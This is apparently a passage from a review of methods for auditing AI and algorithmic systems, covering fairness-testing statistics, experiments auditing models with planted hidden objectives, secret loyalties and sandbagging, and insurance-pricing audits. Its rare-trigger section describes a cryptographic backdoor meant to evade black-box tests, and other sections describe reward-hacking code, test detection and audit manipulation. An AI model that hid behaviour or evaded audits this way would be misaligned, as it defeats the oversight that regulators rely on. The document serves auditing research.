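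In a one-parameter example, suppose the auditor records only whether each advertisement is for a high-interest loan. Each user is shown 200 advertisements, and such loans make up 20% of the first user's and 30% of the second's. The left-hand side is 0.10² ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.0625. With α at 5%, the cut-off is 2 × 3.84 ÷ 200 = 0.0384, so the pair fails. If the auditor had collected only 100 advertisements per user, the cut-off would have been 0.0768 and the same percentages would have passed.

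Cen and Shah link the test to what users do after seeing the feeds. If the algorithm passes, nobody should be able to tell with high confidence from a user's later decisions which of the two feeds that user saw. The auditor needs no data on real users to establish this. The guarantee is asymptotic (it holds as feeds grow very long), and it assumes that items are drawn independently. A platform that avoids showing the same advertiser twice would violate that assumption.

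The procedure also leaves the auditor to construct x and x′. Cen and Shah suggest changing sexual orientation and its proxies together to catch subtler targeting, which again raises the question of what an auditor should hold fixed. If a platform must pass on every pair, false alarms accumulate as they do in any repeated test. Cen and Shah propose letting a set share of pairs fail instead.

### Choosing queries in light of earlier answers

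An auditor can often save queries by using each answer to choose the next question. The trainee-selection software described earlier accepts northerners who score above 30 and southerners who score above 70. An auditor who knows that each district has a single cut-off can start by testing a score of 50, then keep halving the remaining range based on whether the software accepts each score. This finds both cut-offs exactly, using seven queries per district. If the auditor also knows the distribution of scores, they can then calculate that changing the postcode would flip the decision for 40% of applicants.

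The search needs fewer queries because the auditor knows what kind of rule the software uses. If the software also rejected everyone who scored exactly 88, the search would probably miss it.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) generalizes this to an auditor estimating the gap between two groups' selection rates. With random sampling, the number of queries grows with 1/w², where w is the acceptable margin of error. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off, the auditor can instead run a search like the one above on each feature. If the model has d features and each group's features follow a normal distribution, the better of the two methods needs roughly d or 1/w² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better.

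For a linear model with 20 features and a margin of one percentage point, Yan and Zhang's search takes about 560 queries per group, while random sampling would take about 9,600 for the same margin at 95% confidence. But Yan and Zhang also prove that when a class of models is complex enough relative to the margin of error, random sampling is close to the best possible method in some cases. Modern language models are far more flexible than this linear model, so the theory doesn't guarantee a large reduction in queries for them.

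In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two small language models to imitate the audited system's answers so far. One model shows the largest group disparity consistent with those answers, and the other shows the smallest. The auditor then queries the inputs on which the two models disagree most, retrains both models, and repeats this until the gap between the two disparities is small enough.

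Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on a hate-speech classifier with a planted bias and on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that they used to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They measured how much better each system ranked positive cases above negative ones for one group than for another, scoring the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| System | Margin of error | Adaptive queries | Stratified random queries |
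|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a severe bias that the researchers planted. On the commercial model the saving was about fivefold at the tight margin and small at the loose one, and for the first 100 to 120 queries the adaptive method did worse than random sampling. The method also needs labelled test data and a lot of computing power. The range between the imitators contained the true disparity more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues therefore don't treat the range as a guarantee when the imitators are built differently from the audited system.

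One proposal is that auditors report a range instead of a pass or fail. A regulator could then find a violation only if the whole range lies above the legal limit. This seems sensible for discrimination audits, where the limit is often disputed and a court may want to apply a different one.

### Stopping early

Auditors may also want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested a way to do this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The fairness rule allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. After each query, the auditor compared how well the data fitted a gap above the limit and a gap below it, and stopped when one fitted sufficiently better.

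The auditor needed around 200 queries on average for two models with a gap of about 17 points, and around 2,400 for two models with a gap of about nine points. At the smaller gap, 25% to 30% of the audits were still undecided at the maximum of 4,000 queries. An audit of a system close to the legal limit may therefore end without an answer, leaving the presumption chosen at the start to decide the outcome. Pitsiorlas and colleagues present their stopping thresholds as practical settings and don't claim exact error rates for them.

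An auditor who runs an ordinary significance test after every query, stopping once the result is significant, will eventually find even a compliant system at fault if they can continue indefinitely. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system will do badly on chosen kinds of input. The odds are such that, if the system has no weak spots, the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is then at most one in 20, so an auditor who reaches 20 can reject the system at the 5% level. This holds however the auditor chooses the inputs and whenever they stop. In some of their experiments, 20 observations were enough to reject the system.

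Zhou and colleagues also clarify what a pass means when an auditor searches for failing subgroups. They separately test the claim that the system performs adequately for every subgroup above a certain size and the claim that the auditor's search will eventually find a subgroup for which it doesn't. Rejecting the second claim shows only that this particular search failed. It supports the first claim only if the search, given enough queries, would have found any failing subgroup that existed. A regulator should therefore ask how an auditor searched before relying on a pass.

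An auditor also can't directly estimate how often the system fails from inputs chosen for being difficult. If the auditor concentrates on applicants near a cut-off, the flip rate among them will be much higher than in the whole population.

### Models that change after the audit

A company can pass an audit and then replace the model. Yan and Zhang ask what an auditor could still guarantee if the replacement had to give the same answers to the audited queries but could answer all other queries differently. They call an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays within the margin of error for every such replacement.

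This is a much harder standard to meet than accuracy. Suppose one group has a million members and the auditor wants to know what share of them the system accepts, to within 25 percentage points. A small random sample is enough for that, whatever the size of the group. But if the company can use any rule it likes, it can treat everyone outside the sample differently once the audit is over. To guarantee that the estimate stays within 25 points even then, the auditor would have to query about half a million people.

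Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model can fit any set of answers, no choice of queries protects better than random sampling with the right proportion from each group. The range of disparities that the company could produce after the audit is

range = 2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited)

The difference in selection rates can run from −1 to +1, so the largest possible range is 2. An auditor who has queried 10% of each group has narrowed the range only to 1.8.

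Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company could widen an existing gap. Their result can be applied to the trainee software, which selects 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. To widen the gap as far as possible, the company would accept the 400 rejected members of A and reject the 400 accepted members of B, making 800 changes. Each audited applicant can block at most one change. With equal groups, the best possible audit of B applicants still allows the gap to grow by

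(800 − B) ÷ 1,000

If the auditor queries 200 people, the gap can grow from 20 percentage points to 80. Even this result assumes the auditor uses every query on someone whose decision the company would want to change.

These results apply to a company that cares only about evading the audit and can use any model. Real companies also want accurate decisions, and simpler models can't fit arbitrary answers. In Godinot and colleagues' experiments, linear models allowed little manipulation on the two larger datasets, while some tree-based models allowed almost the maximum on two of the three. Verma and colleagues also found less manipulation with actual linear models and neural networks than their worst case allows.

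The theory also assumes that the auditor never returns with new questions. A regulator who can send new queries unannounced has a good chance of noticing a large change in the gap, but would still need to confirm that the answers come from the system in use. Regulators seem to have better reason to conduct follow-up audits than to try to design one audit that no later change can defeat.

### Rare behaviour

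Some behaviour appears only under unusual conditions. A hidden objective might affect a model's answers only when a request mentions a certain company, for instance. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calls inputs that activate such behaviour triggers. If a share ε of test inputs are triggers, the chance that m random queries miss all of them is (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. To reduce that chance to η, the auditor needs about

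m = ln(1/η) ÷ ε

queries. For a trigger that appears in one input in 10,000, a 95% chance of finding it requires ln(20) ÷ 0.0001, or roughly 30,000 queries. For one in 1,000, the figure is about 3,000.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises the behaviour on seeing it. If a biased recommendation looks suspicious only one time in ten, the auditor needs roughly 300,000 queries instead of 30,000. Counterfactual pairs can help, because comparing two answers may reveal a bias that neither shows alone. But if the trigger lies in the part of the input that stays the same, both answers will contain the behaviour and may be identical.

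Srivastava then asks how well an auditor can estimate the harm a system does in use when triggers are rare in tests and common in practice. Let δ be the share of real inputs that are triggers and L the extra harm that a trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an auditor who samples at random from the test inputs, the average error in the worst case is at least

(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

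Suppose ε is one in 10,000, δ is one in 10 and L is 1. After 1,000 queries, the auditor has about a 90% chance of having seen no trigger. The safe system causes no extra harm and the unsafe one causes harm in 10% of uses, but the two will usually have given the auditor identical answers. The formula gives an unavoidable average error of about 2.3 percentage points for at least one of the two systems.

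Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help if the triggers are scattered so that every new query has the same chance ε of finding one. Srivastava constructs such a case and derives a minimum error of (εL ÷ 4) × (1 − mε). Triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in real use as in tests, so with ε at one in 10,000 the minimum error is below 0.003 percentage points. The proof shows that an adaptive auditor may fail to find a rare behaviour, but not that the auditor will badly misjudge a common one.

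Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but practically impossible to find in tests. The construction uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Whoever holds the key can make every real input a trigger. An auditor who lacks the key and can't run the function separately has almost no chance of producing a trigger in any realistic number of queries.

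This result depends on the standard but unproven assumption that such functions exist. It also fails if the auditor can compute the function in the easy direction, by choosing the second part and calculating the first. An auditor who extracted the function from the model's weights could do that. The construction shows that no black-box method can work against every possible model, but Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary training produces models like this.

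Srivastava also gives a sample-size formula for auditors who can inspect a model's internals with a probe, a detector that signals when the trigger is active. The formula is hard to rely on because its correction for the probe's mistakes doesn't work in general. For example, suppose a probe is right 90% of the time, 10% of inputs contain triggers, and harm occurs always with a trigger and never without one. The corrected estimate of the harm per trigger is then about 0.56 instead of 1, and collecting more data would not fix the error.

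All three black-box results assume that the auditor has no sample of real inputs. If the auditor has one and triggers make up one real input in 10, then 30 randomly chosen real inputs have a 95% chance of including a trigger, whereas the earlier example needed 30,000 test inputs. Even the cryptographic construction offers no protection against an auditor with real inputs, because every real input in it is a trigger and the auditor could resubmit one.

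Real inputs don't reduce the number of queries needed if the behaviour is just as rare in use. A trigger that appears in one real request in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 random requests to find, yet on a service that handles a million requests a day it would affect about 100 of them. To find it with fewer queries, the auditor needs a clue about where to look, such as a user complaint.

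## Laboratory experiments that vary the auditor's access

Theory can show that some behaviours will go undetected with any realistic number of queries, but not how much an auditor would gain in practice from seeing inside the model. To measure that, researchers build models with known flaws and give auditors different kinds of access to them. The results of the main experiments of 2026 seem at first to conflict on whether access to a model's internals helps auditors.

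### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues argue that the dispute over access has neglected two other things an auditor needs, enough queries and enough computing power. They varied all three together. Their stand-in for the auditor was a probe, which in their experiments is a small neural network that learns to do one audit task with the information a real auditor would have. The method has four steps:

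1. Choose what to measure and how to score the audit.
2. Fix a level of access, a number of queries and a size of probe, and train the probe on examples with known answers.
3. Score the probe on examples it has not seen, then repeat for every other combination.
4. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well.

If an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries, a regulator could let a company keep its model's internals private in return for allowing more queries. The auditor's access started with the output alone, then added the raw score or word probabilities, then the network's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation) one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

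In one task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding large gaps in some and penalising them in others. They gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each classifier.

In another task, the probe had to distinguish honest responses from those of a dishonest developer. When the auditor submits an input, this developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while leaving the model's confidence about the same.

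The remaining task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

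For fairness gaps, the table shows how much each resource reduced the average error of the estimate. For the other tasks, it shows how much each resource raised the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. That chance is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Task | More access | More queries | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
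| Fairness gap | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Dishonest developer | About 0.19 from output to all layers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little |
| Lies | 0.13 from one hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with the most data |

A fairness gap is a difference between groups' average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. The same should be true of a flip rate, although Goyal and colleagues did not test one. Computing power helped partly because of how they designed the experiment. They trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps, which helped it make good estimates from few queries. A regulator auditing a single system would more likely subtract one group's average from the other's, which may take more queries but needs hardly any computing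 power.

The results for the dishonest developer are more troubling for counterfactual queries. A probe given only yes-or-no outputs scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" doesn't reveal which application produced it. A lender could answer the "purple" half of every pair by running the "green" application a second time, and an auditor who saw only the decisions would record a flip rate of zero. Access to hidden layers helped because they retain information about the input. However, the experiment assumes that the developer hands over the real internals for the substituted input. A developer willing to fake a decision might also fake the internals, though Goyal and colleagues think that would be harder.

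Access to one hidden layer improved lie detection more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. The probe scored 0.92 with the layer and 100 transcripts, 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but only the text and word probabilities, and 0.98 with the layer and 3,000 transcripts. These scores are averages, and results differed widely between models. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a legal rule that set the level of access by testing one model could be wrong for another.

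The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. One of the new kinds came from a model that changes its answer when the question has harmful implications. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guesswork. Extra transcripts often lowered the scores further, perhaps because the probes learned features peculiar to the training lies, such as traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor searching for an unknown objective has no labelled examples of the deception it involves, so they should probably expect results closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

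### Models with a fixed list of inputs

Two experiments with a language model as the auditor support the finding that access to internals adds little when the inputs are simple. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. One network's training labels left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients, so the network underestimated that group's risk.

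The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. In some runs it had to read the weights from its prompt without any tools, and it became unreliable once a network had a few thousand weights. In other runs it could write and run calculations, either on the weights or only on the network's predictions. When it could calculate, Astra identified the planted relationship in all 39 runs, even on the largest network, which had 38,401 weights, and found the group with the faulty labels in all six attempts. It did as well with predictions alone as with the weights.

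In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) then tested Astra on models with planted flaws, trained on data from real stroke patients. This is the test mentioned at the start. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs through queries alone. The three failures all involved the smallest reversal of a risk factor. Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two neural networks, but its description of how the networks worked became only slightly more accurate.

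But Astra's reports contained many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they described real features too small to meet the threshold. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. A regulator could not treat the items on such a list as confirmed, but could test each one with a few more queries.

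A script without any language model found all 24 planted flaws. It was written to look for three known kinds of flaw, and Astra's prompt named the same three. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well either would do if nobody had described the possible flaws in advance.

### Searching for an unknown behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditors who did not know what they were looking for. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

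Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a harsher method that also penalised disclosures. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

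The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It questioned a model at some length, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any of them matched. This standard is generous because a real investigator would still have to find out which guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
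|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated user messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, in batches | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three, without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the auditor drops the conversation format and has the model continue a piece of text, such as the opening of a letter. In user message generation, the auditor has the model write what a user would say instead of the assistant's reply. With prefilled answers, the auditor writes the first few words of the reply and the model has to continue from there. All three methods can bring out material that the model learned to withhold when responding as the assistant.

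None of these tools requires the weights, so they count as black-box access, but an ordinary chat product may not offer them. It usually puts the user's words in a fixed template and doesn't let the user write the start of the model's reply. Even the 35.5% figure for ordinary chat depends on the auditor being able to add to the system prompt, which many consumer products don't allow. A regulator who wants the better tools must therefore ask for a different interface, which a company can provide without handing over the model.

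In the batched versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results to the agent. Without the second model, the agent did no better than with ordinary chat, and it never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking more questions and varying them more.

Tools that read or alter the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. On models that had learned from documents and imitated evasive answers, white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models given the harsher training, white-box tools did slightly worse than chat. Steering towards honesty alters the model's activations to make its answers more candid, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

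The way Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest class of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and undergone the harsher training. On that hardest class, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Raw text completion did best on models trained on documents, which have the same format. Nobody knows which class most resembles a commercial model with a real hidden objective, so 58% is not a good estimate of how often a regulator would succeed.

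### Thinking of the right pair

One of the 14 behaviours, "Contextual Optimism", shows when counterfactual queries help. A model with this behaviour gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. With ordinary chat, the agent rarely discovered the behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent could generate user messages in batches, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

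When the model wrote messages as a user, it repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the agent the idea it had been missing. It tried the same kind of request from users at different AI companies, which exposed the favouritism. An auditor could confirm the suspicion by submitting one mediocre research proposal under two employers' names, several times each, and comparing the criticism. That test needs only a few queries and no special access, but few auditors would think of varying the employer unless something suggested it.

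Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but generating the right one from a large space of possibilities is hard. An auditing agent may miss a behaviour even when it has good evidence. One planted behaviour was to write programs that pass a few known tests without solving the problem. A white-box tool picked out features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described this, but mistook it for ordinary flattery.

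Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much having a hypothesis helps an auditor. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved normally. Auditors then applied five black-box techniques, starting with different amounts of prior knowledge.

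| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and model |

These figures come from 30 responses for each technique and model, so a low success rate could appear as 0%. But the effect of knowing the politician's name is consistent with the AuditBench results.

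Once the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, a counterfactual comparison could confirm the loyalty. In prepared conversations, the trained models encouraged extreme action about 70% of the time when it would benefit the politician they were loyal to, and at most 1% of the time when the researchers substituted a different politician. Without such a comparison, an auditor could easily accuse the wrong model. In one set of 20 automated audits, the smallest model with no loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, compared with 40% for its trained counterpart. Both models were small enough to be led into endorsing extreme views, so a single alarming answer was weak evidence of loyalty.

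An auditor could try every politician with every condition, but the number of audits grows quickly. In a hypothetical case with 50 possible politicians, 40 conditions and 20 audits for each combination, the search would take 40,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger regard an exhaustive search as impractical and recommend starting with the most likely candidates.

Access to the training data gave the auditor a more direct method. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 random training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight came from the loyalty training, five of the seven that received the worst rating came from it. When the share was about 3%, one of the three with the worst rating did. A single such example could give the auditor the politician's name and the kind of user to imitate, which the auditor could then use to build the pairs. Lamerton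 and Roger acknowledge that an attacker might disguise the training data to prevent this.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Goyal and colleagues found that reading one hidden layer greatly improves lie detection, while Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools perform worse than the best black-box ones. These results are compatible because the auditors had different tasks. Goyal and colleagues' probe sorted replies into lies and honest answers after training on labelled examples of both, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench agent had to describe an unknown behaviour in words, without examples. A hidden layer can contain a signal that separates two known categories without helping an investigator work out what to ask about.

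The black-box auditors also differed in what they could do. The probe without internals could not ask follow-up questions, and it received the text only as a compressed word count. A capable language model reading the same replies might have done better, which would reduce the advantage of access to the hidden layer. The AuditBench agent could question the model repeatedly and in unusual formats, which made black-box access much more useful, but it was less skilled at interpreting the output of white-box tools.

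The auditing game described earlier doesn't show how much access to the weights helps either. The team that found the hidden objective had both the weights and the training data, and training documents that describe the objective may help more than the weights.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) identified another reason why studies differ, which is whether the model explains its decisions truthfully. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten fields. Some copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant fields, and the rest to give no explanation. An agent saw the model's decisions on ten random cases and had to predict its decisions on others.

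| What the agent received | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also the best white-box readout | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for a reason worked better than any white-box tool. When its explanations were false, they misled the agent, and access to the model's internals became more valuable. The only white-box tools that helped consistently were those using gradients, which measure how much the decision would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. Other tools mostly detected which fields were present, not which ones the rule used. With three cases instead of ten, the best gradient method led by about ten percentage points when the model gave no explanation or a false one, and its lead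 shrank as the number of cases grew.

A gradient is similar to a counterfactual query made inside the model. The agent in this experiment could not make such queries from outside, because Zhong and colleagues chose its ten cases at random. An auditor who could change one field at a time might find many of the relevant fields without access to the model's internals, so the white-box advantage could be smaller in a real audit. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose its own queries as a next step.

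Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, saw a similar pattern with demographic bias. They trained medical models to favour diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. An agent that didn't know which bias was present audited 163 of these models, starting from ten of each model's biased answers. It identified the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. When the agent could only question the models, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. White-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering the models towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias.

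A regulator auditing those medical models for discrimination would have an easier task than the agent, because the regulator could vary race, sex and age in the same patient description without waiting for the model to mention them. Wang and colleagues used cases with and without the relevant feature to confirm that they had planted each bias.

Some behaviours are hard to detect even when the auditor knows what kind of problem to expect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. The auditors did not know which original models the tested models came from and were not allowed to compare scores between them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the deliberate underperformers. A model that pretends not to know an answer may give exactly the same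 reply as one that really doesn't know. A counterfactual pair helps only if the auditor can guess what would make the model stop pretending.

### Planted behaviours and the choice of models

Almost all of these experiments rely on flaws that researchers planted, which is the only way to be certain of the right answer. Planting the flaws may also make them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas an objective that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Their models also kept some quirks of the original Llama, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail because it was not the planted one.

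Planting a behaviour in a model can cause other damage that affects an audit. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had left their written reasoning visibly unnatural. They planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which restored much of the models' general ability. One white-box tool then recovered the rules better in the models whose abilities had improved most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the white-box tools' poor results in *Pando*. However, the link between improved ability and rule recovery is a correlation, and it was sometimes reversed for the medical models.

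Most of the audited models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Pando* used a model with two billion parameters, and AuditBench used a 2024 model as its target and a small 2025 model as its investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators to need batched tools less. A stronger investigator might also make better use of white-box evidence, such as the programming features that the AuditBench agent misread. But newer targets may hide their behaviour better, and some can detect when they are being tested, so it is hard to predict whether investigators or targets will gain more.

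The results can also depend on what information the investigator has about its task. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested this with Petri, a tool in which one language model (the investigator) generates situations to test another (the target) and a separate judge scores the outcome. They used more recent models, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as investigators and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. One behaviour they studied was cheating on impossible programming tasks, which the judges scored from 1 to 10.

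When the investigator also received a real software project for inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When the investigator received records of the target's past behaviour on a similar test, scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise remained when Slater and colleagues removed the records and left only a short summary of the earlier test. The summary gave the investigator a better idea of how to provoke cheating, which may have mattered more than evidence about the particular model.

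The records made no difference when Slater and colleagues described the cheating in another way, and neither resource had a consistent effect on flattery or on compliance with harmful requests. Even so, the target's score for cheating could more than triple without any change to the target. A regulator who uses an automated investigator to compare two companies' models would need to give it the same instructions and background material for both, and to publish those inputs with the scores.

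## Outside tests of deployed systems for discrimination

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the flaws. Auditors testing a deployed product have no known answer to check their results against, and without the company's cooperation they usually have no more access than a customer. Most of their methods come from economists who tested human employers for discrimination.

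### Matched applications

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented CVs, randomly assigning each a typically white or typically black name. CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks. A better CV raised the callback rate more for white names than for black ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the 2004 gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

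Random assignment means that the names explain the gap, not some other difference between the applicants. But an employer would notice the same CV arriving under two names, so these experiments compare averages and can't show that the name changed a particular decision. Software will often process both versions, so a tester can compare the two decisions directly.

### Insurance quotes

Car insurance in Italy suits this kind of test because the rules are specific. A 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice bars insurers from setting premiums by gender, and in 2014 the Italian insurance supervisor asked companies to stop taking country of birth into account. Insurers' online forms still ask for both. If changing either answer changes the price, the insurer is doing roughly what the court prohibited or the supervisor asked it to stop doing.

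Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, entered 2,160 driver profiles into a popular comparison website in July 2020 and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. They grouped the profiles into blocks of 12 that differed only in gender (two values) and birthplace (six), and ran each block in random order. At the end of 71 of the 180 blocks, they repeated the first query to measure how much prices vary for the same driver profile, for instance because a company is testing new prices on some visitors.

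The table gives the results for the average of the five cheapest quotes.

| Comparison | Median price difference | Pairs within €5 of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | €84 | 5% |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | €78 | 6% |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €53 | 6% |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | €39 | 9% |
| Born in Rome, not Milan | €7 | 5% |
| Woman, not man | €0 | 39% |
| Same driver twice | €0 | 89% |

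The price differed by more than €5 in 61% of the gender pairs, compared with 11% of the identical pairs. The differences favoured women about as often as men, so an auditor who looked only at the median would have wrongly cleared the website of using gender.

Some of these differences came from missing quotes. Among the 5% of pairs with the largest gaps in the man's favour, the company that offered him the cheapest quote was absent from the woman's results 84% of the time. An outside tester can't easily tell whether the insurer declined to quote or the website left the quote out.

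To check whether the website had caused the birthplace gap, Fabris and colleagues ran 288 of the profiles on one insurer's own site. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos paid a median of €213 more there than drivers born in Milan, and in one in 20 pairs the surcharge exceeded €1,100. The surcharge is hard to justify on the grounds that foreign-born drivers learned under different traffic rules, because the form asked when the driver had moved to Italy, and the researchers entered a date two years before the driver got a licence. Claims data could hardly justify the surcharge for Laos either, since only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy. Four of the nine companies appeared to use neither gender nor birthplace, which makes it harder to argue that insurers need to use them.

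*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries. On the same measure, drivers born in Morocco paid a median of €252 more than drivers born in Milan, and drivers born in China €128 more. Prices for identical queries matched to within €5 in 98% of cases. The problem had clearly persisted, but the two audits used different countries and profiles, so they can't show whether it grew.

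Neither audit shows how many real drivers pay the surcharge, because the profiles don't represent the Italian driving population. Both identify the companies only by number. The people affected can't easily find out for themselves. In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, one driver says that insurance sites already hold his details under his tax code, so he can't see what anyone else would pay.

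### Job adverts and job recommendations

An auditor usually can't choose who sees an advert on an advertising platform, but can buy adverts for different jobs, aim them at the same audience and compare whom the platform shows them to. When Ali and colleagues did this on Facebook in 2019, the people shown their adverts for lumber jobs were about 90% male, while those shown their adverts for supermarket cashier jobs were about 85% female.

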